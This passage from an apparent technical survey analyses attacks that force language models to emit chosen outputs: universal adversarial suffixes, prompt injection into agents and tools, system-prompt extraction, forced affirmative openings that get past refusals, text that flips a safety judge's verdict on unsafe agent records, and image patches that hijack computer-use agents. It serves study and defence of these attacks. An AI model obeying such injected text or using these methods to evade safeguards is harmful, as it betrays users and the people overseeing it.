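The bound doesn't imply that some two-token replies are impossible. Let token A have the vector (1, 0) and token B the vector (0, 1). The internal vectors b₁ = (1, 0.9) and b₂ = (0.9, 1) are only 0.14 apart, yet greedy decoding picks A and then B. Shortening a vector without changing its direction multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so the same token wins. Any forbidden pair of vectors can therefore be shrunk until they are less than C apart, and they will still select the same two tokens. This means the bound excludes no pair of tokens that could each win on its own, although it doesn't show that the pair is reachable either. Real models also feed back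 the embedding of the chosen token, not b₁. The negative result offers hardly any reassurance for text, although Jiang and Haghtalab call it "arguably reassuring".

### How this differs from giving every output some probability

Surjectivity adds something even for a sampling model, which has some chance of producing any text, because that chance can be too small for anyone ever to see the text produced. If each of 20 target tokens has a probability of one in 32,000, the model produces the whole target with a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰.

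This changes if an attacker can find an input that makes the internal vector b equal to λh, where h is the target token's vector and λ is a large number. With the two tokens A and B above, λ = 5 gives A a probability of 0.993, and λ = 10 gives 0.99995. Jiang and Haghtalab show that this works for any token whose vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other token's vector. GPT-2 and most later models normalise b once more before they compute the scores. This limits the length of b and therefore the target token's probability, but the target can still have the highest probability of any token.

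Some tokens fail the dot-product condition but are still reachable. For example, a token with the vector (1, 0) scores lower than one with (2, 1) when b points along (1, 0), but higher when b is (0, −1). Tokens that are outscored whichever way b points are rare. Grivas and colleagues checked many public language and translation models and found such tokens in only 13, all of them translation models.

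*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) shows that if no permitted prompt makes greedy decoding produce a given text, then no permitted prompt gives that text a probability above 50 percent under sampling. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if it is above 50 percent, each token's probability must be too. Each token is then the most probable choice at its step, and greedy decoding would pick it. A text can therefore have a nonzero probability under every permitted prompt without ever being more likely than not.

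### How hard it is to find the input

Knowing that an input exists doesn't help an attacker who can't find it. Sälzer and Lange (2022) show in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that deciding whether a network has a permitted input that leads to a permitted output is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

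The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has variables that are true (1) or false (0) and a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. The unit

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. One such unit represents each clause, and further units restrict the inputs to values that can stand for true and false. The outputs of the clause units add up to the number of clauses only if every clause holds, so anyone who can find an input with that total has solved the puzzle. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

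The problem is hard because each ReLU can be either on or off. Once we fix which ones are on, the network becomes linear and standard methods find the input quickly. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that a network with no ReLUs reduces to linear programming, which computers can solve efficiently. But 300 ReLUs have about 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns, too many to try one by one.

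Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-layer ReLU network with one output number is surjective. Such a network is surjective exactly when its output has neither an upper nor a lower bound. With normalisation and a residual connection added, the network is always surjective, so no calculation is needed.

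Results for text are similar. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) consider transformers that accept or reject a text. For an idealised class of these, no algorithm can decide in every case whether there is a text the transformer accepts. Limiting the text's length makes the problem decidable, but it is still NP-complete or harder, depending on how the limit is written. For models that generate text, Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some prompt of limited length makes a transformer give an exact answer under greedy decoding, even for one question. Their proof also starts from a logic puzzle. A prompt makes a variable true by containing its token often enough, and the model can give each token of the answer only if the matching clause holds.

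None of this makes a real model safe, because the proofs use networks built to be difficult, and an attacker needs to succeed only on the model at hand. Yu and colleagues point out that their results concern the best possible prompt and don't extend to the good but not optimal ones that gradient-based searches find. Jiang and Haghtalab add that the steady supply of new jailbreaks suggests computation rarely stops attackers. Their own search was quick, but it could adjust vectors smoothly, while a search for text has to swap whole tokens.

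### An input for every output is not one attack for every input

So far the attacker has written the whole input. Adding a user to the one-dimensional example shows what changes. Let u be the user's number and s the attacker's, and let the model output

s − 2 tanh(s) + tanh(u).

For every user input u, the attacker can still reach every output by choosing s. If the target is exactly 1, then s = 2.99 works when u is 0, and s = 2.19 works when u is 1. But no single s works for both inputs, because for any fixed s their outputs differ by tanh(1), or about 0.76, so there is no universal attack across inputs.

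The result is different if the attacker only needs the model to give a target token. Suppose the model gives that token whenever its numerical output is above 5. Then s = 10 works for every user, since the output is always between 7 and 9. The attack succeeds because the user's influence is limited, and it doesn't depend on surjectivity.

The bound from the two-step proof extends this to a full transformer, though Jiang and Haghtalab don't draw that conclusion. Whatever the user writes, the output vector at the last position is within C of the input vector at that position. If the attacker could make that input vector λh, with λ large enough and h meeting the dot-product condition, greedy decoding would pick the target token for every user. This would force only one token, because the next position holds the embedding of the token just generated, which the attacker doesn't control. The attack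 also requires a vector far longer than any in the vocabulary, so nobody could carry it out by typing.

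## The argument that the available solutions are trivial

A sceptic can object that successful attacks are just disguised versions of the easy ways to make a model give one output for every input. The definition of a forced-output attack excludes changing the model and deleting the user's words, but it allows putting the target output in the added text and asking the model to repeat it. A counting argument proves that any method able to force every target must do something of this kind.

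### Easy solutions and the rules against them

An attacker who could change the weights could train the model until it answered everything with "Service closed."

If some text p produces the target output, an attacker who could intercept messages could replace every user's message with p. Every user would then get the target, so forcing an output for every input would be no harder than producing it once. Under the definition, the attacker can tell the model to ignore the user, but the input still contains the user's request, and the model might follow it.

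The remaining easy solution is to add a sentence such as "Reply only with the words 'Service closed.'" This changes no weights and deletes nothing, so excluding it takes an extra rule. One option is to require the added text to be shorter than the target, which excludes any request that quotes the target in full.

The length rule also excludes attacks that don't copy the chosen output. In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) forced Llama-2 7B, a chat model from Meta, to output a 19-digit number by adding 256 tokens of apparent gibberish. The gibberish didn't contain the number, but the attack fails the rule because the gibberish was far longer than the number.

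### The counting argument

The limit on what short prompts can produce under greedy decoding also applies to text an attacker adds to the user's input. For a fixed user input x, an attacker who wants to force any of N target outputs needs at least N different added texts.

With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᵐ possible sequences of m tokens. For V = 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ attacker texts of ten tokens and about 10⁹⁴ outputs of twenty tokens, so texts of ten tokens or fewer can reach at most about one in 10⁴⁷ of the outputs. To reach every twenty-token output, the attacker must sometimes use a text of at least twenty tokens. This holds for every model with this vocabulary, however good the attacker's search is.

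Suppose a method T works for every target, so that adding the text T(y) to an input forces the model to output y. Two different targets can't share the same added text, because the model would have to give two replies to one input. T(y) is therefore an encoding of y, which anyone with the model can decode by running it. The encoding could be a plain copy, a cipher or a string of gibberish found by a search, but for most targets it can't be shorter than the target.

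The argument still holds when the model samples its replies if the attacker has to succeed more than half the time, because one text can't produce two different replies, each with probability above one half. *Data Reconstruction* (2024), a theoretical paper on recovering training data from models, also uses a threshold above one half when it measures the complexity of a string by the shortest program that outputs it with probability 2/3.

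However, the counting argument restricts only attackers who want a wide choice of targets. It sets no minimum attack length for a single target, so a one-token text could in principle force a thousand-token reply. Even for a list of a million targets, the minimum from counting is only two tokens, because there are 2.5 billion two-token texts.

A short text can force a long reply if the model's weights already store that reply, but the weights can store only a limited amount. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small transformers on random data and estimated that the models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that rate held for a model with 8 billion parameters, it could store at most about 90 million random twenty-token strings, a negligible share of the 10⁹⁴ possible ones.

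Specifying an ordinary sentence takes less information than specifying a random string, because a language model can predict much of the sentence. Morris and colleagues use the standard result that a text that a model gives probability p can be compressed to about −log₂ p bits. Suppose a sentence of twenty tokens takes 4 bits per token, or 80 bits in total. One freely chosen token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so six tokens carry enough information to pick out the sentence. But a model isn't built to decode prompts this efficiently, and an attacker may find no six-token text that works.

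### Compression tests of memorisation

The length rule comes from research on whether models memorise their training data, a question that matters in copyright law. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. They report that a German court found copies of song lyrics in ChatGPT, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures in its training data. If a model outputs a song because somebody pasted in the lyrics, the output is not evidence that the model's weights contain the song.

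An earlier definition counted a training text as memorised if any prompt at all produced it. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, object that a model that is good at repeating would then count as having memorised everything. They propose the adversarial compression ratio:

(number of tokens in the text) / (number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it exactly),

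with greedy decoding. They call a training text memorised if the ratio is above 1. A request to repeat the text always scores below 1, because the prompt contains the whole text plus an instruction. To estimate the ratio, they use an automated search that tries prompts of different lengths. The search may miss the shortest prompt, so the true ratio can be higher than the one they report.

They tested the measure mainly on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. The 1.4-billion-parameter version had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations. Some Wikipedia sentences also counted as memorised, mostly ones that appear many times online. They found no prompt shorter than its target for any of 100 strings of random tokens, or for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models were trained.

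The result for random strings follows almost entirely from counting. At most about one random string in 50,000 can have a shorter prompt, so there was at most about a 0.2 percent chance that any of the 100 strings would have one. The Associated Press result is more informative, because counting does not rule out shorter prompts for predictable text. Schwarzschild and colleagues add that their search can make a model output anything, including random strings and new articles, if the prompt is allowed to be longer than the target.

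A few added tokens can be enough to make a model output text it has memorised, because they only have to select something the model already stores. Schwarzschild and colleagues asked Llama-2 7B for a famous quotation and found two extra tokens that made it give one particular 16-word quotation. When they began the conversation with an instruction not to give famous quotations, the model refused the plain request, but they found another short suffix that produced the same quotation.

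The length rule doesn't exclude every prompt that supplies the answer. Schwarzschild and colleagues concede that "count from 1 to 1000" produces a very long output from a very short prompt, and they set such cases aside as a grey area. Morris and colleagues give the example of asking a model to repeat "cat" 1,000 times, and note that a model can also add two numbers without having seen the sum before. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can continue some repetitive strings, and code with variables numbered in sequence, as easily from context alone as after training on them.

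A more recent challenge is that a model can pass the test on text it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes an experiment with modified code and a looser standard of success, which required the geometric mean of the target tokens' probabilities to exceed 0.9. Under this standard, Llama-2 13B passed on a text newer than its training data, using a 22-token prompt that was shorter than the text. It also passed on a well-known 17-token line from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, using a 14-token prompt. The prompts often contained words from the target, so a prompt can evidently copy the unpredictable words and leave the model to fill in the rest.

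The experiment used a looser standard than the Associated Press result, which required exact output under greedy decoding, so the two don't directly contradict each other. A geometric mean probability of 0.9 over 17 tokens allows the whole line to have a probability of only 17 percent, and one token could be so improbable that greedy decoding would choose a different one.

Other researchers avoid optimised prompts. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) adapts the compression ratio by prompting with the words that preceded a passage in the training data and finding how few of them still produce the whole passage. Morris and colleagues use no prompt at all. They compare the model's probability for a text with that of a larger reference model trained on much more data:

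memorised bits ≈ log₂ max(p_model, p_reference) − log₂ p_reference.

If the reference model gives a text a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the model being tested gives it 2⁻³⁰, the model has memorised about 70 bits. For the word "cat" repeated many times, both models give a high probability, so the difference is close to zero.

Lemley and Cooper expect courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. Text extracted through a long search for an unusual prompt would then be weak evidence against the model's developer. A victim of a forced-output attack has no such reason to care how long the prompt is or where the content came from. The relevant security questions are whether copying works reliably and whether it does harm.

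### Making copying work in any context

Asking a model to repeat something often fails. When Geiping and colleagues directly asked Llama-2 7B to repeat their 19-digit number, it refused, saying the digits were "harmful and toxic". In an attack, the request to repeat also competes with the user's own request, which may come before it, after it or both.

Liang and colleagues looked for wording that would make the model output any chosen payload and disregard everything else. They wrap the payload in two fixed strings, one on each side because the model may be reading unrelated text before and after it. The strings also mark where the payload starts and ends.

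They found the strings with a search that used the model's weights and thousands of training examples. For each example, they took a question from a public collection of instructions and inserted the attack at a random place in the user's text. The target was sometimes a wrong answer to the user's question, sometimes an irrelevant answer in the right format and sometimes the answer to a different question. Half of the examples used JSON, a format with labelled fields that other programs can read.

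They then tested the strings on 800 new examples, in which both the context and the target changed from one to the next. For comparison, they used a plain English instruction to ignore other instructions and output the text that follows. The share of exact matches was:

| Model and output format | Plain instruction | Optimised strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 7B, all examples | 11.8% | 67.8% |
| Qwen-2 7B, JSON | 23.4% | 72.6% |
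| Qwen-2 7B, ordinary text | 0.0% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, all examples | 11.9% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, JSON | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, ordinary text | 0.8% | 53.4% |

The payload was in the input in both columns, so the surrounding strings caused the difference. The plain instruction hardly ever worked for ordinary text but did better with JSON. Liang and colleagues suggest that a model tends to use an answer already in the format the application asked for. These results show that getting a model to copy on command, against the user's wishes, is not trivial, although the copying itself is trivial in the sense that the attacker supplies all the information.

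Some of the failures look like copying errors. In one test, where the user wanted help completing a song, the model output the payload correctly but then went on to copy the attacker's second string and then the user's own words. In another, the model corrected the capitalization of a person's name. Counting outputs with extra text after the payload as successes raises the success rate on Llama-3.1 8B from 54.1 to 63.0 percent. The attack's success rate was also about 10 percentage points higher when it was placed near the end of the user's text.

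These scores average over both contexts and targets, so they don't show how often the attack would succeed across inputs for one particular target, which is the rate that matters for a forced-output attack. A rate of 67.8 percent could mean that the attack works for every target in about two thirds of contexts, that about two thirds of targets work in every context, or some mixture. About a third of the tests failed even on the easier of the two models, so the strings are not universal in the strict sense.

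### Transfer to related models

Liang and colleagues made separate strings for Qwen-2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, and then tried each pair of strings on other models from the same series. Exact matches over all examples were:

| Model attacked | Plain instruction | Strings from the smaller original model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 57B | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 13.0% | 48.8% |
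| Qwen-2.5 14B | 10.5% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 11.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 12.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 6.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.2 3B (smaller than the original) | 11.0% | 13.3% |

Overall, the strings beat the plain instruction on every model, by margins of 2 to 36 percentage points. The Qwen strings transferred better to the next generation of models than to larger models of their own generation. Liang and colleagues suggest that related models may share training data, or that developers may start a new model from the weights of an old one, but they tested neither explanation.

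On some Llama models, the strings worked less well than the plain instruction when the output was JSON. On Llama-3 70B, they succeeded in 19.4 percent of these cases, compared with 25.3 percent for the plain instruction. For ordinary text on Llama-3.1 70B, only 12.5 percent of outputs matched the target exactly, but 76.8 percent began with the exact target, because the model usually copied the payload and then kept writing. That is enough for an attacker who needs a person to read the first sentence, or one whose output goes to a program that reads only the first valid command.

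All these tests were within one series of models, so they provide no evidence of transfer from Qwen to Llama or to another company's model.

### Whether copied content is harmless

Jiang and Haghtalab point out that an attacker who makes a model repeat something must already know it in detail. Such an attack can't reveal private information or dangerous instructions that the attacker doesn't have. If only the attacker reads the output, they gain nothing, and the objection is right.

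The objection fails when something acts on the output. In one of Liang and colleagues' tests, the user asked for a database query to look up customers' names, phone numbers and email addresses. The model instead output the attacker's command, which would delete customers' last names. The attacker already knew the command but didn't have access to the database, which an application that runs the model's queries would provide. Web agents, which are models that operate a browser, are similarly exposed because their outputs are actions. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a search for text that an attacker could put on a web page to make an agent take a chosen action whatever its task.

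Jiang and Haghtalab consider robots the more serious case. An attacker may already know exactly what path would make a drone hit an object at destructive speed, but the path does no damage until a drone follows it. An attacker who can force the drone's controller to output that path can therefore cause damage without learning anything from the controller.

Sometimes an output matters because of who appears to have written it. Geiping and colleagues set up a car dealer's chatbot with instructions that it must never give refunds and that its answers were legally binding. With 64 added tokens, they made it promise a full refund in all 50 sampled replies. Anyone could write such a promise, but it could commit the dealer only if it came from the dealer's own chatbot.

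Attackers can also use copied content to deceive other people. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a paper about documents companies use to show they comply with regulations, lists several ways for an attacker's text to reach somebody else's model. The attacker can hide it in a web page that the model will read, email it to an automated assistant, or trick a user into pasting it. Geiping and colleagues demonstrate the last method with a passage of Chinese characters. A person who doesn't read Chinese might ask a model to translate the passage, and the model replies with a link that the attacker chose. The user trusts this link more than one sent by a stranger.

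A forced output can be as simple as a number. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 37 papers on attacks, includes attempts to alter the scores that a model gives when it reviews or evaluates something. An author who hides text in a submitted paper already knows what a high score is, but wants the editor to receive one.

An attacker can make a model copy text that the attacker has never seen. Many companies give their chatbots a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions at the start of each conversation. Geiping and colleagues searched for one fixed text that would make Llama-2 7B repeat whatever system prompt it had. They tested it on system prompts that the search hadn't used, each with an added order not to reveal the instructions. The success rate, measured as the average overlap between the output and the hidden prompt, was 90.4 percent. Another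 version, which made the model write the hidden prompt into an email command addressed to the attacker, had a success rate of 54.7 percent.

Attacks that make a model repeat its system prompt don't force one output, since the reply changes with the prompt. But they use the same ability to copy text as Liang and colleagues' attack, except that the model copies the application's text instead of the attacker's payload. The assumption that the attacker already has the copied text therefore holds only when the attacker supplied it.

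### Forced openings

An attacker can also obtain unknown content by forcing only the first words of a reply. Jiang and Haghtalab write the reply as ab, where a is a fixed opening such as "Sure, the answer is" and b is an answer that the attacker doesn't know. For a user's request x, the probability of the whole reply is

p(ab | x) = p(a | x) · p(b | x, a).

Suppose a model trained to refuse a request opens with a few words of agreement in only one in a million replies, but gives the answer in 60 percent of the replies that open this way. Without an attack, the answer appears after this opening about six times in ten million. If added text raises the probability of the opening to 90 percent and doesn't change how often the answer follows it, the answer appears 54 percent of the time. The attack only has to produce the opening, because the model will often supply the rest.

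Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They asked questions about the books and used attacks that pushed the model towards an affirmative answer but contained no information about the correct one. The attacks drew out 57 percent of the correct responses from the original model and 50 percent from the retrained version, so the training had mostly hidden the content without removing it.

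The attacker has forced only the opening, because the answer b still depends on the question, as in any jailbreak. The counting argument does not settle whether forcing one identical reply every time requires a payload.

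## The argument from experiments that fixed text already forces a fixed reply

The counting argument sets no minimum length for a text that forces one particular reply, so experiments have to settle whether such texts exist. Researchers have built fixed texts that make a model give one chosen reply to most of the inputs they tried.

Wallace and colleagues published an early example in 2019. In SQuAD, a reading test in which a model answers questions about a passage, adding one of their short strings made the model answer 72 percent of "why" questions with the same violent phrase. In another test, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding a single word to pairs where it does follow cut accuracy on those pairs from 89.94 percent to 0.55 percent.

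Neither model had to generate text. A model built for SQuAD marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage, so the attacker's string had to contain the violent phrase, and the model only had to choose those two positions, however long the phrase was. A chat model, by contrast, has to produce the target one token at a time and then stop.

### The objective

For chat models, researchers take a sample of user prompts x₁ to x_N and look for one added text S that makes this sum as small as possible:

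J(S) = −log p(y | x₁ ⊕ S) − log p(y | x₂ ⊕ S) − … − log p(y | x_N ⊕ S)

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so J adds up a penalty for every token of the target on every sample prompt. Researchers reduce J by gradient-guided token substitution, in which they use the model's gradients to suggest replacements for the tokens of S and keep those that lower J.

If J is below log 2, or about 0.69, the attack succeeds on every prompt in the sample. Greedy decoding always produces a target whose probability is above one half, so each prompt on which the attack fails adds at least log 2 to the sum J. With 50 prompts and J = 3.5, the attack can fail on at most five. This doesn't guarantee success on other prompts, so the experiments below test on separate prompts.

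### Exact replies from chat models

Liu and colleagues minimised this sum for Llama-2 7B using only five training samples. They then tested the added text on seven tasks, using 200 examples of each, and counted only exact matches as successes. The average success rate was 81 percent. Six of the tasks, including grammar correction and spam detection, had rates between 72 and 96 percent. The rate for summarisation, which was missing from the training samples, was only 36 percent. Three handwritten attacks, one of which combined several known tricks, scored zero on every task.

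When the attacker instead wanted the model to give the attacker's content and then answer the user, the attack succeeded most often on summarisation, in 66 percent of cases. The model may have had more trouble stopping after the attacker's sentence than starting it, but the two aims used different added texts, so the results are only roughly comparable.

Liu and colleagues' method is known for using momentum, which carries part of the gradient from one search step into the next. Momentum made little difference to the exact-match rate, which was 79 percent without it, but it helped more when the reply also had to answer the user.

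Huang and colleagues ran a larger test with ten malicious target replies, covering subjects such as fraud, phishing and threats. For each target, they built a 128-token text from 50 training prompts and tried it on 1,000 test prompts. All the prompts came from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. The models also had a system prompt telling them to give only safe and legal answers. The exact-match rates were:

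| Model and method | Mean over ten targets | Worst target | Best target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, Huang and colleagues' method | 90.9% | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| Llama-2 7B, earlier momentum method | 83.8% | 4.3% | 99.2% |
| Vicuna 7B, Huang and colleagues' method | 85.1% | 73.4% | 92.6% |
| Mistral 7B, Huang and colleagues' method | 81.3% | 69.5% | 91.9% |
| Guanaco 7B, Huang and colleagues' method | 80.9% | 71.7% | 94.5% |

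These rates are high for an exact sentence on prompts not used in the search. The momentum method's 83.8 percent is close to the 81 percent that Liu and colleagues had reported, although the prompts and targets were different. However, the four models are less varied than they appear from their names, because Vicuna and Guanaco are both retrained versions of Llama models.

The newer method has the higher mean only because of one target, about bombs. The older method scored higher on seven of the ten targets, and without the bomb target it would average 92.7 percent to the newer method's 90.7. The newer method's clearer advantage is that it needed only about 13 percent as much computation.

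A failed search is weak evidence that no suitable text exists. For the bomb target, the older method found a text that worked on only 4.3 percent of prompts, but Huang and colleagues found one that forced the reply on 93.5 percent. The older method also scored zero on three targets halfway through its run, but by the end it had reached 89.7 and 93.5 percent on two of them.

### When the added text fails

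Huang and colleagues also report several attempts that did much worse:

| Added text | Exact matches on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Fitted to one user prompt (mean of 50 attempts) | 0.6% |
| Fitted to 50 near-paraphrases of one prompt | 5% |
| Plain instruction to output a fake security warning | 6.3% |
| Plain instruction to output a harmless sentence | 39.9% |
| Fitted to 50 varied prompts, target of 50 tokens | 80.2% |
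| Fitted to 50 varied prompts, target of 20 tokens | 92.6% |

The plain instruction was to ignore the previous sentence and output the target. It worked much better when the target was a remark about water than when it was a fraudulent warning, so safety training may explain some of the resistance. It can't explain all of it, because the instruction still failed on three in five prompts with the harmless remark.

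Because training on 50 rewordings of one prompt works hardly better than training on that prompt alone, Huang and colleagues conclude that the training prompts should differ as much as possible in meaning, and they select them that way. But their figures suggest that ordinary variety is nearly enough. Five random selections from the same pool of prompts scored between 80.0 and 90.1 percent, and a selection of the most similar prompts in the pool scored 82.8 percent, which is within that range. Similarity badly hurt the attack only when the prompts were near-paraphrases written by GPT-4.

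The success rate also depended on the number of training prompts, though not in a regular way. It was 46.4 percent with 10 prompts, 87.0 with 20, 76.1 with 30 and 78.3 with 40. Each figure comes from one run, and random selections of the same size can differ by ten points, so the drop after 20 may be chance. Even so, a few dozen examples are evidently enough to find a text that works on hundreds of new prompts. The text must be exploiting something common to ordinary prompts or to how the model handles them.

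The attack succeeds somewhat less often on longer targets. Its success rate was 92.6 percent for a 20-token target and 80.2 percent for a 50-token target. If each token had the same small, independent chance of going wrong, the 20-token rate would imply about 82.5 percent for 50 tokens, which is close to the observed rate. This is only one pair of targets, both of them threats, but it gives no sign of a length at which the success rate drops sharply.

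These experiments show that a fixed text can override most ordinary requests. In the best case, the text failed on only 8 of 1,000 prompts, though such a sample can't establish what happens on all possible inputs. The experiments don't refute the sceptic's claim that the available solutions are trivial, because the added text was more than six times as long as the usual target, and the objective doesn't stop a search from putting pieces of the target into that text.

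### Why a label is easier to force than a sentence

The attacks on Llama-2 and related models relied on access to the weights. *FlipJev*, from October 2026, reports an attack without that access on Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. A developer writes a question about a document, such as whether a news story is about sport, and Jev returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. The attacker can see the probabilities and add a short text to the end of the document, but can't change the question. The added text can't name the subject of the question, so the correct answer stays the same.

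For each of nine datasets, the researchers used ten documents to find one text to add. They then added it to new documents for which Jev had correctly and confidently answered yes. The texts changed the answer to no for 114 of 264 documents, or 43 percent, while a neutral note changed none. In 10,240 tests on emails, common prompt injections, such as commands to ignore instructions and forged answers, never changed a correct decision.

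The success rate varied from 10 percent on news stories and on abstracts of scientific papers to 67 percent on patents. The text that the researchers had found using full scientific papers flipped only half of the new papers, but it flipped 90 to 100 percent of the documents in five other datasets, including the news stories and the abstracts. Each dataset had its own question, so this text was universal across tasks as well as documents. As with the bomb target, the original search had missed a much better text, so the low success rates on news stories and abstracts don't show that Jev handles them robustly.

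Some developers use Jev to check whether an AI agent has behaved safely. In a test of this use, the attacker placed the added text inside the output of one of the agent's tools. The text changed Jev's verdict from unsafe to safe for 9 of 30 new records of unsafe behaviour on one benchmark and 1 of 30 on another.

Forcing a yes or no is easier than forcing a sentence because the attacker has to win only one comparison. Suppose Jev gives yes a probability of 0.99. The margin of no is then log(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, so the attacker must raise it by more than 4.6. For a 20-token sentence, the margin must be positive at every token and at the stop token. If an added text achieved this at each of the 21 steps on 98 percent of inputs, and the failures were independent, the whole sentence would appear on about 65 percent of inputs. The real figure would probably be higher, because a forced opening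 makes the rest of the sentence more likely.

A label also takes less information to specify. Choosing between yes and no takes one bit, while an ordinary 20-token sentence takes roughly 80 bits at 4 bits per token. The model is also already set up to give either label, since each is the correct answer for some documents, whereas the attacker's sentence might not be correct for any.

Without the weights, it is also easier to search for text that forces a label than for text that forces a whole sentence. When a change to the text raises the probability of "no" from 0.01 to 0.05, the attacker can see the improvement and build on it. A whole sentence might start with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Raising that to 10⁻²⁰ would be great progress, but an attacker who saw only the model's replies would not notice it. Liu et al. and Huang et al. could measure such progress because they had the weights.

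The 43 percent success rate for labels and the 90.9 percent that Huang and colleagues reached for sentences can't show which model is more robust, because the conditions were too different. Huang and colleagues used texts at least four times as long, had gradients to guide them, and used five times as many training inputs.

### Images that force a reply

The most reliable forced replies come from attacks on models that read pictures. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. They changed the pixels in a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or in a picture on a social media page. They tried to force two commands, 33 and 52 tokens long. One would exhaust the computer's memory and the other would open a website of the attacker's choice.

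Along with each patch, the model received between 3,900 and 6,200 tokens of text, including the user's request, the agent's standing instructions and a description of everything on the screen. Aichberger and colleagues tested the patches on 12 new requests combined with 12 new screens. The model produced the exact command every time under greedy decoding and in 75 to 90 percent of attempts at temperature 1. Producing all 52 tokens correctly 90 percent of the time requires an average probability of about 0.998 per token, so the margins were large as well as positive.

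The patches that achieved this were fitted to many requests and screens at once. When Aichberger and colleagues fitted a patch to one request and one screen, it worked on 57 to 100 percent of new requests under greedy decoding, but never on a new screen. They also fitted a single patch to three models, one of which had 90 billion parameters. On that model, the patch worked on new requests and screens every time under greedy decoding and 96 percent of the time at temperature 1. So the attack isn't limited to very small models, provided the attacker has the weights.

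The 144 combinations tested were less varied than they seem, because they reuse the same 12 requests and 12 screens. The desktop screens differed mainly in where the icons were, and the patch was always in the same place.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, compared images and text directly. They tried to make LLaVA, a 13-billion-parameter model, give one exact sentence in reply to 1,000 new instructions. Each colour value in an image is a whole number from 0 to 255, and they limited how far the attacker could change it:

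| What the attacker controls | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Image, each value changed by at most 2 | 0% |
| Image, each value changed by at most 4 | 94% |
| Image, each value changed by at most 8 | 99% |
| Image, each value changed by at most 32 | 100% |
| 32 tokens of added text | 13.5% |

In most of the text failures, the model wrote the whole target and then added some wrong tokens. A looser measure of success that counted these outputs would have made the gap between text and images much smaller. Text can also do better than 13.5 percent, as Huang and colleagues' results with longer texts show.

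### Why continuous inputs make the search easier

An image is easier to optimise because an attacker can change it by small amounts. A gradient predicts how the loss will change, but the prediction is accurate only for small steps. If gᵢ is the gradient for colour value i, and the attacker moves every value by a small amount ε in the direction that helps, the loss falls by about

ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|),

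where d is the number of values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Suppose each has a gradient of only 0.001, on a scale where colours run from 0 to 1. Changing each value by 4/255 then lowers the loss by about 2.4. No single change matters and a person would hardly notice them all together, but they add up.

An attacker can't change text in small steps. Replacing a token often moves its embedding too far for the gradient to predict the effect accurately. The attacker has to test the replacement, and one that helps on one prompt may hurt on another.

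An image can also hold more of the attacker's instructions than text can. A 128-token text from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry at most about 1,900 bits. If each of an image's 150,528 colour values can move by up to 4 in either direction, each has nine possible settings, and the image can carry about 477,000 bits. Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because Bailey and colleagues' attack failed completely with a limit of 2, when an image could still carry about 350,000 bits. Lowering the limit from 4 to 2 also halves how much small steps can reduce the loss, which may be why the attack stops working so abruptly.

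Using a picture may also help the attacker because the image encoder turns it into a sequence of vectors that don't have to match the embedding of any token in the vocabulary. An attacker who controls a picture is therefore closer to the situation in Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem, where the attacker chooses vectors freely, than one who can only type. But the attacker sets only the pixels, so the vectors are limited to those the encoder can produce.

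Text attacks may do worse than image attacks because the search methods are weak, rather than because models are more robust to text. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes a test of this. The researchers used brute force to find texts that made GPT-2 produce a very unlikely token, then gave the same problems to two existing search methods. Every problem had a solution, but the better method solved only 11 percent of them, or 31 percent when it could use ten times as many tokens. In the same paper, image attacks on four versions of vision-language models succeeded every time, although they aimed at harmful openings and not complete replies. The text searches tested are older than the ones Huang and colleagues used, but the result still shows that a text attack can fail even when a solution exists.

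### Images that change the reply without controlling it

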